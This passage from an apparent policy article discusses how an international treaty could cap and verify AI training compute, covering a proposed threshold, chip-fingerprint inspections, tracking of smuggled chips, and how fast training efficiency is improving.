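A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, proposed a limit of 10²⁴. A developer could exceed it in 90 days with about 320 chips, few enough to hide in an ordinary office building. The institute's draft treaty would therefore require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

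Inspectors would also need to know what a registered data center is doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. Undeclared training would leave fingerprints that matched nothing in the record. Inspectors would need to sample only a small share of the chips. The method would first require changes to hardware and software, and no government has tried it on a frontier model. Companies also now improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, and this kind of training is harder to distinguish from ordinary customer use.

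Governments would have to find the chips too, and the United States has struggled to track those it restricts. US officials spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, was smuggling Nvidia chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, they put it on a trade blacklist only in November 2026, after a scandal over its former executive's relationship with Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang. Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to verify where their chips are. China and the United States would each have to let foreigners make similar checks inside their data centers.

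Better training methods make this more urgent. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. Reagan's 1981 offer took six years to become a treaty. If the trend continued for that long, the number of chips needed would halve nine times, and training that now takes 32,000 chips would take about 60.
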